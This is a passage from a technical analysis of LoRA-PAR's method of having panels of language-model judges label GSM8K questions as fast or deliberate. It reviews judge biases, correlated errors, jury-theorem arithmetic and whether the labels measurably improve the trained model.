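A small classifier matched 86 percent of the labels, but it had much more information than GPT-4o, which saw only the text of each problem with the numerical details removed or paraphrased. The classifier also received the limits on input size and the acceptance rate, which is the proportion of submitted solutions that succeed. The result is therefore better evidence for using performance data such as acceptance rates than for preferring a small classifier to a language model.

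Stronger judges can be more biased. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 217 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, of which 77 were easy, 75 medium and 65 hard for students. GPT-5 labelled 181 of them easy and none hard, while the older GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43 percent of the hard questions. GPT-5.4 labelled 180 easy. From the published percentages, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 must have labelled at least 70 of the same 140 medium and hard questions easy, so a panel of the two would have been unanimous and wrong on those questions.

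With more reasoning, GPT-5 also called more questions easy, though it still put them in a similar order. When Wang and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from minimal to medium, its rank correlation with real difficulty fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.46. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, fell by about half, from 0.41 to 0.20.

Models from different companies share the tendency to underestimate difficulty. All ten models that Brant and colleagues tested rated the Brazilian questions too low on average. OpenAI's o3 was about 3 points too low on the ten-point scale, GPT-4o about 1.8, and most of the others about 1. Averaging the ten models' ratings would still have given results that were too low. Adding a constant to each model's ratings corrects the average without changing the order of the questions, but calculating the constant requires a sample of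 questions whose difficulty is known.

Model judges can also overestimate difficulty. In *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5's difficulty ratings of 769 questions about quantum science with those of three researchers. On a five-point scale, the researchers put most questions at level 2 or 3, while GPT-5 spread them almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. Minami and colleagues suggest that long descriptions and many equations may have made elementary questions look hard, or that GPT-5 may have failed to tell the middle levels apart. They did not test either explanation.

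The scale may have contributed, because its definition of level 4 covers both problems that take some thought to solve and problems with an obvious solution but very tedious steps. GPT-5 may have given more weight to the tedious steps than the researchers did. LoRA-PAR's criteria leave similar room for interpretation.

The October 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues provides the broadest recent comparison of judges. Besides the licensing questions for doctors, its twelve judges rated questions from an examination for physician assistants, in both cases with and without a guide, or rubric, from Claude Opus 5. Seven of the models also judged which of two questions was harder, for 1,200 pairs from each examination in both orders. The table averages the results over the judges:

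| Measure | Doctors, no rubric | Doctors, rubric | Physician assistants, no rubric | Physician assistants, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with real difficulty | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Weighted kappa, five bands of difficulty | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Pairs judged correctly | 58% | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| Same choice in both orders | 78% | 75% | 77% | 72% |

Without a rubric, the judges' rank correlations on the physician assistants' questions ranged from 0.02 for Nemotron 3 Nano to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5. The rubric worsened the ranking for eight of the twelve judges on the doctors' questions and ten on the physician assistants'. But it improved the weighted kappa for nine judges on the doctors' questions and seven on the physician assistants', probably because it led judges to use more of the scale.

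Pairwise comparison was only modestly better than guessing. Without a rubric, the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, was right on about 63 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rubric made most judges more likely to change their answer when the order of the questions changed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a judge weighing several criteria may emphasize different ones depending on which question comes first.

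The rubrics give reason for caution about LoRA-PAR's criteria. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics from real examination results, and none treats question length as a major source of difficulty. The one for comparing physician assistants' questions advises judges not to decide by the apparent number of reasoning steps, and not to call a question easy because the required fact seems elementary to a language model. Medical questions depend more on recall than GSM8K's problems do, so step count may be more useful for GSM8K.

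Nearly all these studies measure difficulty for people, not for models. In *RIDE* (2025), human ratings of mathematics problems had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the error rates of 35 language models. A judge's accuracy in these studies may therefore not show how well it predicts a model's failures. LoRA-PAR's judges could still be biased in the same ways as the judges in these studies, because they have no results from LLaMA2 7B to correct their impressions.

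### Judge biases and single-question labels

Research on model judges is mostly about grading answers, and some of the biases found occur only when a judge compares two answers or grades one it wrote. The table sorts the main biases by whether they could affect a fast or deliberate label.

| Bias | Effect when grading answers | Effect on a label for one question |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge favours an answer because of its position | No second question to compare, but the order of the labels or examples could matter |
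| Length | The judge favours longer answers | A long question or solution could look as if it needs deliberation |
| Self-preference | The judge favours its own writing | Unlikely, unless the judge or a related model wrote the question or answer |
| Wording | The verdict changes with the instructions | Applies fully |
| Anchoring | Earlier scores pull the new score towards them | Applies if the judge sees earlier labels or ratings |

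Length is the most worrying of these for LoRA-PAR. Model judges can rely on length much more than people do when grading. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The paper points out that common precautions, such as using several judges or reversing the order of the answers, reduce random variation but not biases that the judges share.

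Length may also influence labels for questions. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) examined 378 multiple-choice questions that two models wrote for university courses. The models labelled each question easy, medium or hard as they wrote it. They gave harder labels to questions with longer text and answer options, but the labels had a correlation of only 0.06 with how hard students found the questions. Questions with longer options were slightly easier for students.

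In this study, about 70 percent of the questions were answered correctly by every student, so there was little variation in difficulty to predict. The models also had to write two questions at each level in every set of six, so they may have lengthened a question to make it look hard. The correlation between length and label does not show that length would influence a judge labelling a question it had not written.

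A developer could test this by adding an irrelevant sentence to a short problem, or by shortening a long one without removing anything the solver needs. If the judge's label changes but the target model's benefit from deliberation does not, the judge is relying on length. To test a whole set of questions, the developer could adapt a measure from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which subtracts a judge's accuracy when the better answer is shorter from its accuracy when the better answer is longer. The equivalent for question labels is to compare how often the judge wrongly labels long questions as deliberate with how often it does so for short ones.

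LoRA-PAR's prompt could introduce order bias, because it always puts the System 1 criteria and example before those for System 2. Swapping them on a sample of questions would show whether the order affects the labels. Self-preference is less of a concern for GSM8K, because people wrote its problems. It could matter for datasets that a language model wrote, if a judge from the same model family labels questions as simple because they resemble its own output.

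*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores in a prompt make a judge's evaluation less independent. A developer who puts fifty questions in one prompt to save money may create a similar problem, because the judge's earlier labels remain in the context as it labels the rest.

### Showing the judge the answer

LoRA-PAR's judges see the answer as well as the question. They therefore don't have to solve the question, but having the answer may make it seem easier than it is. Li and colleagues call this kind of problem the curse of knowledge, in which a capable judge fails to recognize what a weaker solver would find hard.

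Reference answers have had mixed effects in research on grading. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that adding one to a judge's prompt brought only modest gains unless the prompt also explained how to use it. LoRA-PAR's prompt has no such explanation. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges often ignored a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges compared responses with an answer of their own, which made their verdicts more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

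These studies are about judging whether a response is correct, but a judge that labels questions has no response to check. A wrong reference answer could still lead it to mislabel a question, for example by making a routine calculation look like a trick question.

The studies of difficulty don't show how much seeing the answer affects judges' ratings either. Li and colleagues showed every judge the correct answer and collected no ratings without it for comparison. Brant and colleagues gave their judges only the question and its options, and all ten still underestimated difficulty. Seeing the answer therefore can't be the only cause of underestimation, though it could worsen the problem.

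None of these studies tests how seeing the answer changes a fast or deliberate label. A developer could have the same judges label a sample three times: with the question alone, with the final answer added, and with the full worked solution. For the apple question, the final answer adds only the number 19, while the worked solution shows both calculations. If the judges chose deliberate more often after seeing the full solution, they might be judging by the number of steps shown. The developer would need the target model's results to check whether the extra deliberate labels were right.

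## What a majority vote adds

Huang and colleagues expect the majority label to be more reliable than any one judge's label. The argument goes back to a theorem about jury verdicts that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voting always helps under the theorem's conditions, but one of them is that the jurors' errors are independent, and language models often make the same errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

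Suppose that an odd number of judges, *n*, each choose between two labels, of which one is correct. Every judge is right with the same probability *p*, and one judge's errors make another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that the majority is right is

*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every *i* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges from *n*. Condorcet's theorem states that if *p* is above one half, *P*ₙ rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

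If three independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority of five such judges is right 83.7 percent of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90.1 percent of the time. Going from one judge to three adds 8.4 percentage points, and going from three to five adds 5.3.

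The condition that judges are equally accurate matters in small panels. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, the majority is right only 79.2 percent of the time, because the two weaker judges can outvote the better one. The examination study by Li, Chen and colleagues had a similar result when weaker models were added to an average.

Judges also need to be better than chance on each kind of question, not just overall. Suppose that 80 percent of the questions in a training set need deliberation, and that each judge labels 90 percent of these correctly but only 40 percent of the fast ones. A single judge is right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote of five independent judges is right 86 percent of the time, but accuracy on the fast questions falls from 40 to 32 percent. This matters in LoRA-PAR because the fast label decides which questions the model learns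 from in SFT.

### Questions that mislead every judge

LoRA-PAR's judges label each question separately, so no judge can influence another, but their errors may still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at a problem, also make votes correlated. The judges all read the same prompt, question and answer, and they probably learned from much of the same text.

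A second invented example shows how much this can matter. On 80 percent of the questions, each judge is right 85 percent of the time. The other 20 percent have a misleading surface feature, such as a long story around a one-step sum, which cuts each judge's accuracy to 10 percent. Within each group of questions, the judges err independently. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70), so a developer who tested the judges one at a time would see no difference from the first example.

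| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% |

A majority vote of five judges labels 97 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, but less than 1 percent of the misleading ones. A single judge labels one misleading question in ten correctly by chance, and voting removes most of these correct labels. Adding more judges cannot raise the panel's overall accuracy above 80 percent.

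Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for common causes affecting the judges' votes. They assume that judges are independent once those causes are fixed, and that circumstances are more likely to favour the right answer than to favour the wrong one to the same degree. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones but remain fallible. Their accuracy approaches the probability that circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither. For a panel of language models, this limit therefore depends on how often the questions and the prompt mislead the models, and adding more models does not change it.

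### The effective number of votes

Error correlation, *φ*, measures how strongly two judges' errors coincide. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If two judges are each wrong on 30 percent of questions, they will both be wrong on 9 percent if their errors are independent, and on about 17 percent if *φ* is 0.391.

Unlike kappa, error correlation can be calculated only if the correct answers are known.

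A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, converts the correlation into an effective number of votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average error correlation over all pairs of judges. If each judge's error has variance *σ*², the average error of *n* independent judges has variance *σ*²/*n*. For *k* correlated judges, the variance is *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula for the effective number.

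When *φ* is 0.391, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, five to about 2.0, and nine to 2.2. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of votes approaches 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. In the example with misleading questions, *φ* is 0.43, and five judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes.

The effective number does not predict how often the majority will be right. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on selected questions so that a group of judges with a known bias would be wrong on them together. Reversing 20 percent of the answers made the majority less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Because the correlation is averaged over all pairs of judges, it can be low even when a few judges make the same errors and decide the vote.

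### Nine judges worth two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is performing" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on a stage". A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI collection, split equally between pairs on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

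The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8 percent, so eight more judges added 0.2 percentage points. Kohli simulated nine judges that had the same error patterns at each level of difficulty but voted independently. Their majority was right on about 94 percent.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of these verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy.

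Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people had agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. People's errors were also correlated, though less so. Ten human labels per pair were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the collection.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' output more random did not help; the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason in writing before they answer (chain-of-thought) raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2 percent. This result is a reason for concern about LoRA-PAR, whose two named judges are both reasoning models, though the task was different.

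Using models from different companies also helped little. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent votes. Part of that drop comes from having fewer judges, but the best judges also tended to fail on the same difficult items.

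On three other collections, the vote was 2.5 to 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge. In one of these, RewardBench, judges choose the better of two responses, so they have two options, as with a fast or deliberate label. The panel scored 92.7 percent there and the best judge scored 95.5 percent. The nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

### Larger panels and stronger judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models on the three collections of sentence pairs and stories that Kohli had used. The effective number was still only 2.0 to 2.2. They found that a panel of the most accurate models was never the best one. Replacing one or two of its members with less accurate models that made different mistakes raised the vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but they needed the correct answers to choose the replacements.

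Stronger models tend to share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. On another with 71 models, the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies and with different architectures.

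With only two labels, two judges that are both wrong must have chosen the same label, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100 percent for LoRA-PAR. Error correlation is more useful there because it measures how often the judges are wrong on the same question.

The strongest judges also do badly by that measure. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. A mixture of six strong models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, because strong and weak models mostly failed on different pairs. But its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models alone, because the weaker judges' lower accuracy outweighed the benefit of more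 independent errors.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a larger loss from voting. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

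The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them. This figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

Repeated votes from one model add the least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports the error correlation between repeated runs on a test of paired responses as 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kish's formula, five votes from one of the Qwen3 models are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model are worth about 1.3 or 1.4.

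### Weighted votes

A plain majority gives every judge one vote. If the judges' errors are independent but their accuracies differ, a developer can do better by giving more weight to the more accurate ones. For two labels, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a judge who is right 90 percent of the time gets 2.2 and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4. In the earlier panel of one strong and two weak judges, the strong judge would always outvote the other two, and accuracy would rise from 79.2 to 90 percent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule when the judges are equally accurate, as repeated runs of one model are.

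A developer without correct answers does not know how accurate each judge is, but can estimate this from the votes alone using a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method can start by treating the majority labels as correct and estimating how often each judge gives each label when a given label is correct. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every question, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A judge that often contradicts the consensus ends up with less influence.

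The method assumes that judges err independently given the correct label. In simulations where this held, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that the learned weights beat a plain majority vote whenever the judges differed in quality. But *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which uses several models to check financial reports, notes that language models violate this assumption because they share training data and design. If most judges make the same mistake, the method can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give less weight to a judge that was right.

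Kohli's results are consistent with this. On MNLI, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent, below the plain majority vote's 72.0 percent. On a collection about choosing the more plausible explanation for a story, it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, gave 72.2 percent on MNLI. Across all four collections, these two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the plain vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

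Kohli also tried weights based on the measured correlations between judges. These weights raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7 to 94.1 percent but lowered it on the story collection from 88.7 to 86.2 percent, so a developer could not rely on them for a new task.

### The case for panels

Comparing the vote with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because a developer usually does not know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI, so the vote was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge chosen at random. On the Colombian questions, the vote scored 84.3 percent, almost 10 points above the average model, and beat 11 of the 15 models. The best judge also varied by task. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on two of the other collections.

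In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that, across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli reconciles this with the nine-judge results by noting that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with an average judge, not the best one. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote of three models generally matched people's labels for election-related posts better than single models did, especially when the three came from different families. The majority did well on clearly defined categories, but subjective ones such as satire remained harder.

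*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested panels that returned the median of their members' scores. No panel was reliably more accurate than its best member on any of the seven sets of ratings. A developer with a sample of correctly labelled questions may therefore do better to use it to find one good judge than to rely on a vote. Without such a sample, a vote offers some protection against choosing a bad judge.

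### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

The split between the judges is informative even when the majority label is no better than the best judge's. In Kohli's main test, the vote was right on 90.9 percent of the unanimous pairs and 63.1 percent of the others. The published results also allow a finer comparison, limited here to pairs on which the nine judges used at most two of the three labels:

| Vote | Pairs | Majority right | Prediction for independent judges |
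|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Verdicts with even one dissenting judge were less reliable. Keeping only the unanimous verdicts would discard two-thirds of the questions, while accepting one dissenter would keep half of them at an accuracy of 86.5 percent.

A narrow vote should reduce confidence even if the judges are independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time after a vote of 8 to 6. If each adviser is right with probability *p*, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin of *m* votes and equal (*p*/(1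 − *p*))ᵐ.

When five judges vote 3 to 2, the margin is 1, so the majority is right 70 percent of the time, as often as a single judge. Such splits would occur on 44 percent of questions. The invented vote on Martha, Tim and Harry's apples split this way, so its label of "deliberate" would be no more reliable than one judge's opinion, even with ideal judges.

Disagreement can also show that a question is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed much more on texts that also divided human coders. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or instructions rather than model-specific errors. For fast and deliberate labels, a split could mean that the benefits of reasoning for the target model roughly equal its drawbacks, in which case either label would do little harm. It could also mean that the judges interpret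 "multi-step" differently, in which case the split gives no information about the target model.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement to decide where experts should spend their time. It measures the entropy of the votes, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split between two labels. With five judges, a 4–1 vote scores 0.72 and a 3–2 vote 0.97. A developer could use the same score to choose which questions to test on the target model.

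A developer who tests only the disputed questions would miss those on which every judge makes the same mistake. In the example with misleading questions, five judges are unanimous on 47 percent of questions, and their verdict is right on only 75 percent of those, while the majority verdict is right on 81 percent of the questions on which they disagree. The judges are unanimous more often on the misleading questions than on the ordinary ones. Kohli found instead that unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but 29 of the unanimous verdicts were still wrong, and nothing in the votes distinguished them from the rest.

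None of these researchers measured fast and deliberate labels, and none tested prompts that tell judges to act as a weaker model. Kohli mentions that giving the judges personas could change how their errors are correlated. Judges might make more of the same mistakes if they have the same crude information about LLaMA2 7B, or fewer if their information about it differs. In a preliminary test for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the expert persona, which suggests that roles may have little effect. If the error correlation in LoRA-PAR's panel lies between the 0.20 that Hossain and colleagues measured for five small open models and the 0.56 for their three strongest, its five judges are equivalent to between 2.8 and 1.5 independent votes.

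## Whether the labels improve the trained model

Labels are worth producing only if they improve the target model. Huang and colleagues test this by splitting GSM8K's training questions in six ways and training LLaMA2 7B on each split. Labels from five role-playing judges gave the best model, but it solved only 23 more of the 1,319 test questions than a model trained on a random split.

### Six ways to split GSM8K

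| Source of the labels | Accuracy | Questions solved | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ without role-play | 25.32% | 334 | −7 |
| Random split | 25.85% | 341 | 0 |
| QwQ with role-play | 26.23% | 346 | +5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with role-play | 26.84% | 354 | +13 |
| Three role-playing judges | 27.07% | 357 | +16 |
| Five role-playing judges | 27.60% | 364 | +23 |

The judged labels rank in the order that Huang and colleagues' theory predicts. QwQ did better with role-play than without it, three judges did better than one, and five did better than three. If all five sets of judged labels were equally good, chance would produce an order that fits the theory this well about one time in 60. This is the table's best evidence for the labels. It would be stronger if Huang and colleagues had published the prediction before they saw the results. The panels of three and five probably also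 share judges, which would make their scores similar.

The theory also implies that a random split should come last, but it beat QwQ's split without role-play by seven questions. A gap that small could easily be chance, but the comparison provides no evidence that a strong model's ordinary judgment is better than random assignment.

Most of the improvement came from training itself. LLaMA2 7B solved 13.3 percent of the problems before fine-tuning and 25.85 percent after training on the random split, a gain 88 percent as large as the best labels produced. Labels made more difference in Lin and colleagues' study of questions about images, where random ones produced only about half of the best labels' gain.

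The table gives little evidence about the separate effects of role-play and voting. Only QwQ labelled the questions both with and without role-play, and the results differed by 12 test questions. Labels from three judges beat those from DeepSeek-R1 alone by three questions, and labels from five beat them by ten. Every panel used role-play, so voting might work equally well with a plain prompt.

All six models were trained with SFT only, so the comparison leaves out the RL stage, which uses the deliberate labels. If SFT used only questions labelled fast, as in the full method, a judge that labelled more questions fast also produced a larger training set for LLaMA2 7B. Part of a higher score could therefore come from the extra examples rather than better labels.

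Ordinary LoRA training, which has no split, did better than any of the six. Its accuracy is 30.63 percent in one of the paper's tables and 27.8 percent in two others, possibly because the settings differ. The 30.63 percent is for LoRA weights added to both the attention and feed-forward parts of the network, but the table does not give the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The 27.8 percent is for one epoch, but the tables do not specify where the weights were added. If the settings were the same, two runs of one method differed by 37 questions, which is more than the 23-question difference between using five judges and splitting at random.

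### Whether chance could explain the gap

The gap between five judges and the random split is 1.75 percentage points. If each model had answered its own random sample of 1,319 questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√[(0.276 × 0.724 + 0.2585 × 0.7415) / 1,319] ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 5.1 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss as well as a substantial gain. A test of this size would also usually miss a real effect. If the true gap were 1.75 points, an unpaired comparison would find a significant difference only about 17 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 10,000 test questions for each model.

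Both models answered the same questions, however, which allows a more sensitive test. McNemar's test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If one model alone solved *b* questions and the other alone solved *c*, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level when

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) > 3.84

The five-judge model solved 23 more questions than the other model. This lead is significant only if the two models differed on at most 137 questions, for example 80 that only the five-judge model solved and 57 that only the other one did. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 517, so significance requires a correlation of at least 0.74 between their errors. That is possible for two versions of the same model, but Huang and colleagues do not publish the answers to individual questions. For the three-judge model, which leads by 16 questions,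 the limit is 66.

Another source of chance is the training run. Two runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the examples may change. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for their comparison, but another of their experiments contains some accidental repeats. It varies two settings, *α* and *β*, the fractions of the shared weights that SFT and RL may change. Since *β* has no effect until RL begins, the three SFT scores for each *α* should differ only by chance:

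| *α* | SFT accuracy in three runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88%, 18.12%, 18.35% | 0.76 points |
| 0.5 | 23.65%, 24.79%, 24.94% | 1.29 points |
| 1 | 27.75%, 26.99%, 27.14% | 0.76 points |

These scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points within each row, so the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The 1.75-point gap is 2.4 times that, just short of the 2.45 or so needed for significance with so few repeats.

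Of the two calculations, this one favours the labels more, but it accounts only for variation between runs on one set of test questions. It also uses the best of several labelling methods, which tends to exaggerate the gap. The labels could plausibly improve the model by one or two points, or not at all.

### Why the larger gains do not isolate the labels

LoRA-PAR's main results show much larger gains. Some of them use PiSSA, a version of LoRA that derives the starting values of the added weights from the original ones. The table lists GSM8K accuracy after each of two epochs:

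| Target model | Method | First epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | PiSSA, SFT twice | 30.78% | 33.59% |
| LLaMA2 7B | PiSSA, SFT then RL | 30.63% | 37.45% |
| LLaMA2 7B | LoRA-PAR with PiSSA, 90% of importance | 28.73% | 38.97% |
| LLaMA2 7B | LoRA-PAR with PiSSA, 95% of importance | 30.86% | 41.85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA, SFT then RL | 67.25% | 69.83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA-PAR, SFT then RL | 68.69% | 81.65% |
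| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA-PAR, RL then SFT | 70.81% | 68.46% |

The highest score for LLaMA2 7B, 41.85 percent, is 8.3 points above PiSSA with two epochs of SFT. RL accounts for some of this gain, because PiSSA followed by RL reached 37.45 percent without LoRA-PAR. The remaining 4.4 points could come from the labels, the choice of which weights to train, or both.

The choice of weights matters. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights that account for 95 percent of total importance instead of 90 percent, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the same labels. The experiment with *α* and *β* also used one set of voted labels throughout, and accuracy after RL ranged from 19.03 to 34.37 percent. Both effects are larger than the 1.75-point difference between five judges' labels and a random split.

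For Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA-PAR beats LoRA with SFT and RL by 11.8 points, a gap far too large to be due to which test questions were chosen. But DeepSeek-R1 alone labelled the training questions, so voting can't explain the gap. The order of training had an even larger effect. When RL came before SFT, final accuracy was 13.2 points lower, and LoRA-PAR did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA with RL. Huang and colleagues suggest that SFT may overwrite the reasoning that the model learned in RL.

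Some of Qwen's improvement may also come from learning to format its answers correctly. Before fine-tuning, it scored 21.91 percent with no example in the prompt and 62.02 percent with one. A single example can't have taught it much arithmetic, so it could probably already solve many of the problems but did not give the answers in the expected form. LoRA-PAR's RL stage rewards correct formatting as well as correct answers.

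The results on other tests are weaker evidence. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, LoRA-PAR's best version scored 27.43 percent and PiSSA with RL scored 25.61 percent, a difference of three problems. Small differences on the multiple-choice test MMLU mean little, because every version of PiSSA, with or without LoRA-PAR, scored between 22 and 26 percent, about what guessing among four options would achieve. LLaMA2 7B scored 46.48 percent without fine-tuning.

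Zhan and colleagues also trained a model on modes chosen by majority vote, and it scored 88.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had enlarged the network, trained it to match the outputs of DeepSeek's models and added a new form of reinforcement learning, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of the vote either.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would run all of LoRA-PAR, including RL, several times and change only the labels. It would need at least five sets:

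- labels from five role-playing judges
- labels from the same five judges without role-play
- labels from one role-playing judge
- the first set of labels, shuffled at random among the questions
- measured labels, from LLaMA2 7B's own attempts with and without reasoning

Every set of labels should provide the same number of fast questions and the same number of deliberate ones, so that none gives the model more examples for SFT or RL. LoRA-PAR also uses the labels to decide which weights each stage trains. A developer could first train the same weights in each stage for every set, to isolate the effect of sending questions to SFT or RL, and then repeat the experiment with weights chosen using each set's labels.

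*TRACES* (2026) ran a shuffled control of this kind on GPT-4o-mini's labels for the steps of a reasoning trace, keeping the proportion of positive labels the same. Models trained on the original labels made steadily smaller errors in predicting them, while models trained on shuffled labels barely improved. This shows that the original labels follow a pattern in the text, but it need not be the intended one, since labels that recorded only the length of each step would also pass this test. An experiment on LoRA-PAR should therefore compare how many problems the trained models solve. Shuffling labels only among questions of similar length would also show whether they carry any information beyond length.

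The experiment would need a modest amount of computing time. Huang and colleagues report that one epoch on GSM8K took less than an hour for SFT and about 13 hours for RL on a single graphics processor. Five runs with each of the five sets would take about 350 hours, or 15 days, on the same processor. If scores varied as little between runs as in the accidental repeats, five runs per set would usually be enough to detect a difference of about one point on GSM8K's test questions. Scores may vary more with RL than with SFT, in which case the experiment would need more runs.

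### How much label errors should matter

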